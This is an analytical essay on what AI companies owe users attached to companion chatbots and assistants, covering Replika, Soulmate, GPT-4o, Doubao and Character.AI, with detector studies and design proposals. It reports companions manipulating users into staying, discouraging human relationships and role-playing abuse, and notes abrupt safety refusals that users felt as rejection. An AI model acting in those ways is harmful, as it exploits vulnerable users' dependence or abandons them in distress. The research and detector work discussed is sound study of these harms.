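Restricting access is a poor way to protect adults from harmful attachment. A company could ask new users whether they are lonely and turn away those who say yes, but lonely people have the fewest other places to go, and they would soon learn to say no. The man with the heating bill would have passed any such test, because on the first day he only wanted help with a bill. Protecting adults like him depends on how the assistant behaves after they start using it.

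## What is owed to users who are already attached

Companies often learn that a product is risky only after many people have grown attached to it. By then, a preventive change can hurt the users it is meant to protect. How a company should act depends on how badly people are hurt when these relationships end, and on whether it owes attached users more than it owes its other customers.

### Replika's change of character

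On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. Luka tightened its age checks and, without warning users, removed erotic role-play, until then a paid feature, worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject". Users with free accounts, who never had the feature, apparently noticed changes in personality too.

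The study covered 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika, written in January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from 4 posts to 63. Negativity did not rise comparably in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the removal very probably caused the increase. The posts can't be used to estimate how many users suffered, though, because people with a grievance are more likely to post.

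The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users on Reddit, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close human friend, though less close than to a close relative. Seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version. The regulator had been worried about children, but much of the harm fell on adults who had paid for the feature.

### Soulmate's last week

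The developer of Soulmate, another companion app, shut it down in September 2023. Its users had about a week's warning, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Banks, of Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions about the closure in the days before and after it. Most described the loss as a death, some literally and others metaphorically. They often prepared for the ending with their companions, and most saved the companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform.

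These people knew they had been talking to software. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Banks summed up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Syracuse University reports that a few were disappointed, while others were distraught. They had volunteered through an online forum, so they were probably more upset than the average user.

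Banks worries that people in this position may grieve without support because nobody around them sees a real loss. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found descriptions of similar grief, as well as separation distress and depressive symptoms, after updates, new filters and shutdowns. Most of these studies are descriptive, so they establish that such reactions occur but not how common they are or how long they last.

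### Bans that end relationships

Character.AI acted for graver reasons. After families sued it over teenagers' suicides, it announced in October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling its measures "extraordinary steps". Poonsiriwong and colleagues accept that ending relationships with an AI is sometimes essential, but argue that it becomes traumatic when a company does nothing to ease the transition. They have in mind users like the teenager who had managed their mental health with an app and lost it for being a minor.

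A similar thing happened to adults in China when rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Alibaba's Qwen removed its companion features at once. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before it deleted the characters.

One Doubao user interviewed in Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The habit had become an addiction and kept her clinging to the past, so she was the sort of person the rules were supposed to help. But when the ban removed the character, she grieved, moved her data to the sister app, and then paid for another copy of the character on a third platform.

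### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, collected from X over the next nine days. Two researchers read them all. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, including 6% that expressed both. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

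The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are not typical users, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. They do show that attachment and material dependence can occur together among users of a general-purpose assistant, and that one decision can hurt people in both ways.

Lai also looked at how people wrote about losing their choice of model. Of the 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 52% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the rest. This link is not very surprising, because complaining about a lost choice is already close to complaining about a lost right. Expressions of grief, however, were about equally common in both groups. Letting users choose when to switch might therefore make them less angry but not much less sad.

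A much larger study of the same movement, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. Posts about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company made up about 15%, as did posts about people's experiences with the model.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of the first protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some users had needed more time to switch and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, but that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is at least a hundred thousand people. They probably included many of the most attached users, because they had kept choosing the old model for months after a newer one became the default.

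### Whether newer models had lost their empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. If they were mistaken, OpenAI might have owed them little more than an explanation. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations in which a user described troubles such as grief, panic or suicidal thoughts. They sent the same messages five times to each of three models, GPT-4o and two newer ones, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies.

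| Score out of 10 | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 (difference could be chance) |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in the models' approach to safety for a loss of empathy. The newer models detected danger more often, but they were also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

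The test does not support so strong a conclusion. GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, stood in for the model that had actually replaced GPT-4o. The researchers told every model to be warm, which could hide differences in how warm the models are without that instruction. The scores also cluster near the top of the scale, where small differences are hard to detect. The protesters missed a particular character, with its own humour and habits, which an empathy score does not measure, and an equally kind replacement would not make up for losing it.

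### Why a company might owe these users anything

Munn and Weijers (2021), in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, were early to argue that AI companions are different from other products that companies discontinue. A driver who loves a car has no claim on the manufacturer to keep making it, but Munn and Weijers held that a company that enables friendships with AI, and especially one that profits from them, is responsible for protecting them. They noted that when Replika's owner put some features behind a paywall in 2020, users found that their AI friend would no longer hug them.

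Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, gives a fuller argument based on reliance. Suppose a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust, and the client tells her about his fears and his family. She cannot then drop him and say that she never promised anything. If her firm wrote her script, the firm has obligations too, because it designed the reliance and benefits from it. Lange thinks the same is true of a company that gives its AI a warm persona and a long memory so that people will rely on it. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel the obligation, because the product keeps encouraging the reliance.

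A company can also take on a duty by choosing to meet a need. The concept of care in Manzini and colleagues' framework rests on this idea. Someone who drives a disabled neighbour to hospital had no obligation to start, but she should not stop on the morning of an appointment. The blind man who gets around his city with an assistant could argue that its developer owes him a similar duty, even though he feels no affection for the assistant. Replika's owner invited lonely people to turn to its product by advertising a companion "always here to listen and talk".

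Lange's main concern is the company's power over the assistant. A friend who turns cold can at least explain herself. If an assistant turns cold after an update, the user can ask it why, but the company made the decision and takes no part in the conversation. Lange compares this to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls for Christian's eloquence while Cyrano, hidden, feeds him the words. Even if she knew, she could not hold Christian to words that weren't his. Such power isn't wrong by itself, since novelists have complete power over characters whom readers love. Lange objects when a company combines it with a design that leads people to expect the commitment of a friend.

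The man with the heating bill is a harder case because the developer never intended its product to be a companion. Lange says that a developer that can foresee people using its product this way, and lets them continue, has a weaker version of the duty. It must either steer people away from companionship or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

A therapist's duties are one model for those obligations. Therapists, like lawyers and doctors, are fiduciaries, who must put a dependent person's interests before their own. Lange argues that a companion company has at least as strong a duty, because it helped to make its user vulnerable, whereas a therapist's client was vulnerable on arrival. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares losing an AI used for mental health support with the end of counselling. It cites a study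 in which clients who had agreed to stop felt prepared, while those whose counsellor had decided for them were more often disappointed and worried.

The comparison with therapy is imperfect, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. A therapist negotiates the ending with one person she knows, but a company usually ends a service for everyone at once, for business reasons. The comparison also supports less than some attached users want, because therapists do end treatment and must stop it if they find that it is harming the client.

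Reliance seems the strongest of these grounds, because it depends on what the company did and applies equally to people. Its limit is that after August 2025, anyone who used GPT-4o had reason to know that OpenAI might withdraw it again. Lange replies that knowing such facts doesn't stop people from forming expectations when the product encourages them. That explains why the loss hurts, but it doesn't show that users were entitled to expect the model to last. A duty to end relationships carefully is therefore more plausible than a duty never to end them, and Lange does not ask companies to sustain them forever.

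### Notice, continuity and help with leaving

Careful endings begin with notice, and companies have differed greatly in how much they gave.

| Case | Warning | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | Nothing at first; earlier users could get the old version back after seven weeks |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | About a week | Copies they made on other platforms |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Paying users regained the model within days |
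| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth |
| Doubao, July 2026 | Up to two weeks, then three months to move characters | Copies on a sister app |

Advance notice costs a company little and lets users say goodbye. One GPT-4o user wrote that they wished they had been able to. None of these cases shows how long the notice period should be. A week was enough for many Soulmate users to save a persona, but it is very short for someone who needs to find a therapist. Lange also proposes having independent reviewers examine updates that affect existing relationships and letting users postpone a personality change for a while.

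Continuity means keeping the old version available or letting users take something of it with them. De Freitas and colleagues tested the first approach by asking 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The average was 51 when the update made the companion cold, and 39 when the company also let users go back to the original. People whose companion had not changed, but who could also go back, averaged 16. Being able to go back helped, but much of the sense of loss remained. The update was imagined, and a real user who gets the old companion back might recover more fully, or might stay afraid of the next update.

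The other possibility is to let users take the companion elsewhere. Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure* summarises a proposal by Giulia Trojano to give users a right to move their data, so that a company could not simply delete a companion. How much this would help depends on what users think the companion is. Most of the Soulmate users in Banks's study tried to recreate their companions. The person who had lost Rui would have had little use for a file of old conversations without GPT-4o to continue them. A student in Kunming who had talked to a Doubao character for more than five hours a day built similar characters on other platforms, but they all disappointed her.

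Some people will need help with the loss itself. Munn and Weijers ask companies to tell users where to find grief support. Kelly and colleagues want earlier and more personal help for those at high risk, such as people who have recently thought about suicide. This targeted help is the hardest part of the duty to carry out by emailing everyone, because companies first have to find the people at high risk.

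### A model that users love and families blame for deaths

Preserving attached users' access to a model can conflict with safety. While some users were pleading for access to GPT-4o, families were suing OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to their relatives' suicides. A company has to decide what to do with a model long before a court rules on whether such allegations are proven.

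The case for keeping GPT-4o is that its users chose it, many say it helps them, and losing it will hurt them. In one #Keep4o post, a user credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. But the people who confide in a model most may be those it serves worst. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scripts, a minor gradually disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. If real conversations are anything like this, a company would find it hard to justify leaving the model unchanged for vulnerable users just because they are fond of it.

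Retiring the model removes that danger but may create another. After Replika's change, Reddit moderators thought users were distressed enough to need links to suicide hotlines. Lives could be at stake whether the model is retired or kept, and nobody has measured either risk well enough to compare them. Users may also move to something less safe. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it announced no change to its API, which other companies use to build products on its models, so some of those companies could have kept offering GPT-4o.

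A company can also restrict the model by closing it to newcomers and minors, setting an end date some months away, and having a newer model check each conversation for signs of crisis. Luka did part of this when it returned the old Replika only to earlier users. These restrictions keep newcomers from becoming attached to a model they would lose, and give existing users time to prepare. But if the newer model detects a crisis and takes over the conversation, a desperate person may feel abandoned by the one listener he trusts. The newer model should probably correct dangerous replies and add a way to reach human help, while letting the old model continue the conversation.

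Restricting the model for a fixed period is the best of these choices if the company can make it reasonably safe in the meantime. If it can't, it should retire the model quickly, even though this will cause grief, just as a therapist should stop a dangerous treatment that the client likes. The six months between GPT-4o's return and its retirement gave people time to adjust, but access depended mainly on having a paid account, which is a poor indicator of who is at risk.

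The case for retiring an AI companion is stronger when the user is a minor, because minors are less able to judge the danger and missing a crisis can have the worst consequences. A 15-year-old's attachment is as real as an adult's, so a company that ends the relationship has even more reason to involve a parent or counsellor.

### Whether looking after users licenses attachment

Promising good mitigation could lead to more of the attachments that need it. A company that gives long notice, keeps old models running for a while and pays for counselling might conclude that it is then free to make its assistant as lovable as it likes.

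Lange rejects this conclusion. He imagines that the financial firm treats its clients fairly and warns them of every change, but still trains its advisers to win deep personal trust while reserving the right to reassign them at any time. He thinks the firm still does something wrong, because it encourages clients to expect continuity that it has arranged not to owe them. In his view, enough good can outweigh this wrong, but meeting the other obligations does not remove it.

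Yet people often create a need and then meet it, and we don't usually object. Someone who adopts a puppy makes an animal depend on her, and does it no wrong if she looks after it. But she has committed herself to its care, whereas the financial firm is still free to walk away. This suggests that Lange's objection weakens as a company binds itself more firmly. A developer that published a model's weights, so that users could run it on their own computers for as long as they liked, would give up much of the power that worries him, but also the ability to fix the model if it proved dangerous.

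The experiment with reverting suggests that even a company that binds itself cannot fully repair the loss. A company should therefore count the grief of an eventual ending as a harm when it decides how warm to make an assistant. The benefits of warmth may still be greater, for example for housebound people with few visitors. Lange also asks companies not to let an AI say "I'll always be here for you" unless they will keep that promise. This is a form of prevention by design that follows from the duty to existing users.

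The effect of this duty depends largely on whether anyone can enforce it. A company can advertise a voluntary promise without spending anything on it until it falls due. An enforceable duty makes every attached user a future expense, which gives the company a reason to avoid needless attachment. But it could also tempt the company to leave a harmful model running because ending it properly would be expensive.

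### When the company runs out of money

Caring for users when a service closes costs money, which a failing company may not have. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it handles its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it was seeking to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

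Those assets included private conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The 2025 ban had ended teenagers' open-ended chats, but the company still had records of what young users had confided.

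The opening bid in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale was $10 million, from a company formed a day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Promises about users' privacy would end once the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). When consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist, it said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

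The same bidder won the auction in December with an offer worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the platform would keep running under a new owner committed to its safety standards. The News International reported that the deal also covered user accounts. The deal still needed the court's approval.

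Kelly and colleagues give insolvency as an example of the worst kind of ending, one that is unplanned and unannounced. Character.AI's adult users seem likely to avoid this, but mainly because someone wanted to buy the platform. A company that relies on whatever money it has left at the end is least able to meet its duty to users when they need it, which is a reason to set the money aside earlier.

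Whether the duty passes to the buyer depends on why the duty exists. The buyer did not encourage users to rely on the characters, as Character.AI did. But it gets the power to change or delete every character, and it is paying for a platform whose value comes partly from users' attachment to them. It would be odd if the buyer could buy the benefit of that reliance without any of the obligations. Creditors may object that such obligations lower the sale price and so take money from them, though they did nothing wrong. The best reply is that creditors can claim only what the company was free to sell. If it promised to keep conversations private, it was not free to sell them without that condition.

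The sale also brings two parts of the duty into conflict. Transferring the conversations to the new owner keeps the characters going, while deleting the conversations protects what users said in confidence but may leave a character with no record of its user. People will reasonably disagree about which matters more. A man who has told a character about his affair may want his conversations deleted, while a widow may want to keep all of hers. The seller could ask each adult for consent before the transfer and treat silence as refusal.

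## Measures for relationships that have already formed

A company that wants to help attached users has to identify who is in trouble, respond to them in conversation, help them rebuild other support, and change or end the relationship when milder measures aren't enough. A mistake in the first step undermines the later ones. If a detector misclassifies a novelist drafting love scenes as someone in love with a chatbot, even a kind suggestion to see friends will be misplaced.

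### Detectors that check the AI's replies

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, one of two recent detectors that look for problems in what the AI writes. SHIELD is a set of instructions that turns an ordinary language model into a supervisor. The supervisor reads the user's message and the companion's reply and checks for five problems: encouraging over-attachment, ignoring boundaries, role-playing abuse, manipulating the user into staying, and discouraging human relationships. If it finds one, it shows the user a warning.

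The researchers put 100 artificial prompts to five language models. One researcher, who had worked as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these, a sensitivity (the share of real problems a detector catches) of 59%. It passed 411 of the 433 acceptable replies it checked, a specificity (the share of harmless cases a detector leaves alone) of 95%.

About 63% of SHIELD's warnings were correct, but this figure depends on how common bad replies are. The researchers designed many of the test prompts to provoke bad replies, and 13% of the replies were bad. If only 1% were bad in ordinary use, about 10% of SHIELD's warnings would be correct. The test also used single exchanges and no real users, so it didn't measure whether people would heed the warnings.

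*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. The researchers created 1,300 scenarios, each with a user, a matching companion character and a situation that might lead the companion into one of 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation, control or encouraging self-harm. One language model played the user and pushed the companion toward that harm. Ten models, including the one that played the user, took turns as the companion without being told the test's purpose. A separate model judged the results.

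On average, the companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange and 28.1% of those with seven. In the harmful seven-exchange conversations, only 16% of the failures came in the first reply. Rates at seven exchanges ranged from about 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 58% for Qwen3-32B. The simulated user was trying to cause harm, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the increase with conversation length is a good reason for detectors to read whole conversations.

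Liao and colleagues then used the failures to train a detector called CompanionGuard. It correctly classified 73.5% of the test examples as safe or unsafe, a modest gain over the 62% it would have scored by calling every example unsafe. The published scores imply that CompanionGuard caught about 74% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. The safe examples were difficult because each came just before a conversation went wrong, so the detector would probably raise fewer false alarms in everyday chats.

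CompanionGuard was better than the best general-purpose model at identifying which harm had occurred. Averaged across the 13 harms and the safe category, it scored 68.3 out of 100, compared with 57.2 for the general-purpose model. CompanionGuard's score fell to 41.5 on a set of real companion conversations.

Neither detector is meant to find attached users. The man who first asked about his heating bill has an assistant that never pleads or manipulates, so he could grow more dependent without either detector flagging a reply. The detectors are still useful to attached users, because a companion's threats and pleas probably affect them most.

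### How many users show signs of attachment

To find people like him, a company has to look at the user's side. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to fondness. Platformer reported more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI appears not to have updated the estimate since October 2025, although it has changed its models several times.

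The 0.15% estimate comes from imperfect detection. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result for something this rare, and it gives no error rate for the estimate. There is also no agreed standard for a true case. The review that Dolan describes found that people's involvement with robots and chatbots covers a wide spectrum, so the count depends on the threshold a detector uses.

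Looking only for affection would also miss some people who rely heavily on an assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that summarises chats while protecting users' privacy. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and appeared to send what Claude wrote almost unchanged. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users may have relied on Claude without feeling any affection for it.

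Companies can't rely on users to tell them when a relationship is harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track one person's reliance as it grew.

### Why most flags would be wrong

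Suppose a company has a million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are true cases. Assume that its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Both figures are assumptions, and far better than SHIELD's scores. The detector would catch 1,350 of the 1,500, but it would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. The share of its flags that were correct would be:

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

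The detector is unlikely to be wrong about any one person, but so many people don't have the problem that false positives outnumber the true cases. The next table shows how the result changes with specificity when sensitivity stays at 90%.

| Assumed specificity | True cases flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
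| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |

With 800 million users, a detector with 99% specificity would raise about 9 million flags a week, roughly 8 million of them wrong. Clinicians could not review that many. If the detector picked up attachment rather than the harm attachment does, even the correct flags would include people who are strongly attached and doing well.

At 99% specificity, a flagged user is still about 80 times as likely as the average user to be a true case. That justifies a gentle question, but not locking the account or emailing a relative. For signs of suicide risk, a company should accept many more false alarms and offer help at the first clear sign, because missing a true case could lead to a death.

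A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example, a second detector of the same quality would leave 1,215 true cases and only about 100 false ones, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. But this assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Running the same software again next week would repeat many of the same errors, because the novelist would still be writing love scenes. The simplest independent check is to ask her what the conversations are for.

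Companies can also combine evidence over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. In its tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes cover only these risks and harm to others, so they would not help the man with the heating bill. Similar notes could help detect dependence, which shows up as repeated behavior, but the company would have to keep them for months. They would amount to a file on the user's emotional life, which many people would reasonably refuse.

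### When the safety measure does the harm

False alarms matter more if the response to them hurts people. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of companion apps and general-purpose assistants in November 2025. One said that when ChatGPT moved a conversation into its safety system, the tone changed sharply and a blue badge appeared below the reply. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the participant said, adding that it felt like a punishment.

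Another participant described a false positive, in which filters activated during a harmless conversation about female sexual health. Participants were still open to some safety measures. One preferred the fixed banners in Google's Gemini, which caution users without changing how the AI talks. Another supported interventions related to suicide, but not restrictions that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

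These interviews show how some people experienced safety measures, but not how common such reactions are or whether the measures prevented something worse. Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, and the participants were still using their companions. The study therefore probably missed people whom a safety message had persuaded to stop.

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that occurs when a safety rule suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. They reason that confiding in an AI makes people feel safe with it, so a refusal at the worst moment feels like rejection. The user may then feel ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without any transition, which the profession regards as abandonment.

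The evidence for this hypothesis is uneven. Users' accounts support the claim that refusals can feel like rejection. One person on the Chinese platform RedNote described "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. But Ni and Yang present no data showing that refusals discourage people from seeking help later, which is the most serious part of the claim, and they call for research on it.

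They also propose a remedy, the "compassionate completion standard". They describe it as a design hypothesis and had not tested it. The assistant would explain its limits before any crisis. When a limit applied, the assistant would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the limit in plain words, offer at least two safe options and help plan the next step. It would also take responsibility for the limit, for example by saying it is "about how I'm designed, not about you".

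Much of this is ordinary courtesy and would cost a company little to adopt. But some of the sample wording could deepen dependence. In one line, the AI promises that when the user comes back, "we can keep building on what's working for you". In another, it mentions what is "safe for both of us", which implies that the AI is in danger too. The full sequence has about ten stages, which is too many for someone in immediate danger who needs a phone number.

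### Responding without a change of voice

The interviews suggest that an assistant should raise a concern without changing its tone. OpenAI gives an example of how it trains ChatGPT to respond when a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply thanks the user, says that the AI is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is the best part, because the answer could be shyness, a bereavement or a bullying family, each of which needs a different kind of help. However, the reply also says "I can be here anytime", which works against the aim of not replacing people.

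According to OpenAI, clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The company's automated test rated 97% of GPT-5's replies as following its rules. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on sensitive conversations in general, so the 97% score does not mean that experts would approve of nearly every reply. These figures measure the quality of replies and do not show whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends.

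With the man with the heating bill, the assistant could reasonably start by asking one question in its usual manner: "You've mentioned your brother most nights this month. Would you like to work out what you'd say if you rang him?" If he says no, the assistant should drop the subject for a while. He loses nothing if the detector was wrong about him, so a question like this is worth asking even if most flags are false. If the pattern continues and he says that he is sleeping badly or wants to stop, the assistant can suggest firmer steps, such as ending the nightly talks at eleven.

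### Rebuilding other support

Users who are advised to talk to other people may not be met with kindness. One woman whom Eom and colleagues interviewed posted a screenshot of a chat with her AI companion and deleted it within two hours because of harassment. She has also received death threats. Another participant, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their own support group. Eom and colleagues argue that this stigma cuts users off from people who might help them think critically about the relationship, and so makes them more dependent on the AI. An assistant should therefore suggest someone in particular, such as a relative the user trusts or a counsellor who will not ridicule them, and help the user work out what to say.

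In their work on the "death" of chatbots, Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four design principles, two of which concern relationships that have already formed. The first is to design "for practice, not artificial intimacy". In their mock-up, the AI offers to rehearse a conversation with a user who is nervous about approaching a possible new friend at lunch. A label marks the exchange as role-play, an exit button stays on screen, and afterwards the AI asks what the user learned and how they might use it.

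The other measure is to design "for relatedness, not dependency". The app reviews kind or brave things the user has done recently, suggests contacting a friend they haven't spoken to for a while, and lets them write the message on the spot. This is more useful than general advice to socialise because the user can act before the impulse passes.

Both designs suit people who have someone to contact but lack the confidence to do so. They would do less for a housebound man whose friends have died. He needs a visitor or a lift to a lunch club, which an AI company can help him find but can't supply by improving its chatbot's conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that designing for a transition to human companionship "assumes destinations that may not exist for all users".

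### Why some users keep trying to repair a lost companion

The other two principles concern endings, and come from the researchers' analysis of how people react to them. The team collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities, of which 307,717 still had readable text. Two researchers read a random sample of 500 and judged that 50 were about the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI. The team then used a language model to search the rest. In the sample, the model found 41 of those 50 but also picked out 27 irrelevant posts, so its count of 86,551 in the full collection overstates how many were about endings. If the sample's rate of one in ten held throughout, there would be about 31,000.

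The researchers closely read about 800 posts in six rounds. They compared new posts with earlier ones, looked for exceptions, and stopped when two rounds in a row added nothing new to their categories.

Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company's software. If it became cold after an update, they believed that the company had trapped the real, unchanged companion behind a safety system. To rescue it, they tried new prompts, loaded old conversations into other services and asked strangers for workarounds. A partial success can keep users hoping, and the next failure feels like another loss. One user who kept reloading an archive of conversations wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

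Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain this as ambiguous loss, a concept the family researcher Pauline Boss developed for cases in which people can't tell whether someone is gone. A companion that keeps its name but answers differently fits this description well. Users who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily, since they knew what had happened and why.

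The contrast is plausible but less clear than this summary suggests. The paper's table lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response in all seven patterns it identifies, including permanent loss and endings that users chose. People who believe a problem can be fixed are also more likely to post asking for help, while people who accept a loss may post once or not at all. Those who chose to leave may also have been more ready to leave. The posts therefore can't show that making an ending clearer would help someone recover.

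Users who hoped a withdrawn version would return were sometimes right, since Luka and OpenAI both restored versions they had withdrawn. When a company gives in to protests, its users learn that the next loss may be temporary too.

The third principle is to design "for closure, not ambiguous loss". In the mock-up, the app detects that the user has made social progress, such as contacting a friend despite anxiety, and invites them to consider ending the relationship. The companion says goodbye and the app lists what the user has achieved. The fourth is to design "for restoration, not rumination", which means allowing for both grief and getting on with life. The app reviews the skills the user practised and gives examples of when the user has already applied them with other people.

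No trial had tested any of the four principles when the paper appeared in February 2026. Under the closure design, some users will stop mentioning new friends if doing so leads the companion to suggest saying goodbye. It would be safer to let the user raise the subject of ending the relationship, or to offer that option at fixed times unrelated to their progress.

### Choosing how to end it

A company can end or change a relationship in several ways, and can combine them. The table compares four. No study described here has tested them against one another, so the comparison is based on users' accounts and reasoning from them.

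| Way of ending | What it offers the user | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | No sudden shock | The user can't tell whether the companion is changing, faulty or gone |
| Advance notice | Time to say goodbye and arrange other support | Distress starts earlier, and the user may spend the time fighting the decision |
| Export of the companion | A record to keep, or a copy to use elsewhere | A copy that is almost right invites endless repair |
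| Clear final ending | No doubt about whether the companion will return | The company can't undo a mistake without reviving that doubt |

Gradual change is the most likely to create ambiguous loss if the companion becomes a little colder each week, because the user notices that something is wrong but has no event to mourn. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend a better form of gradual change, in which the old and new models run side by side for a time so that the user can get to know the new one while the old one stays as it was. They also suggest a "sunset mode", in which the companion itself can talk about the coming change. Otherwise, it might chat happily about next month when the company has already announced that it will be gone by then. But the companion should not say that it is afraid or doesn't want to go, because that would turn the goodbye into another plea to stay.

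Notice also has a drawback, since most of the rise in separation distress in the British trial came just before participants lost access. This is a reason to pair the notice with something to do, such as saving conversations or arranging to see someone, and to avoid a daily countdown. Withholding notice would only postpone the distress and remove the chance to prepare.

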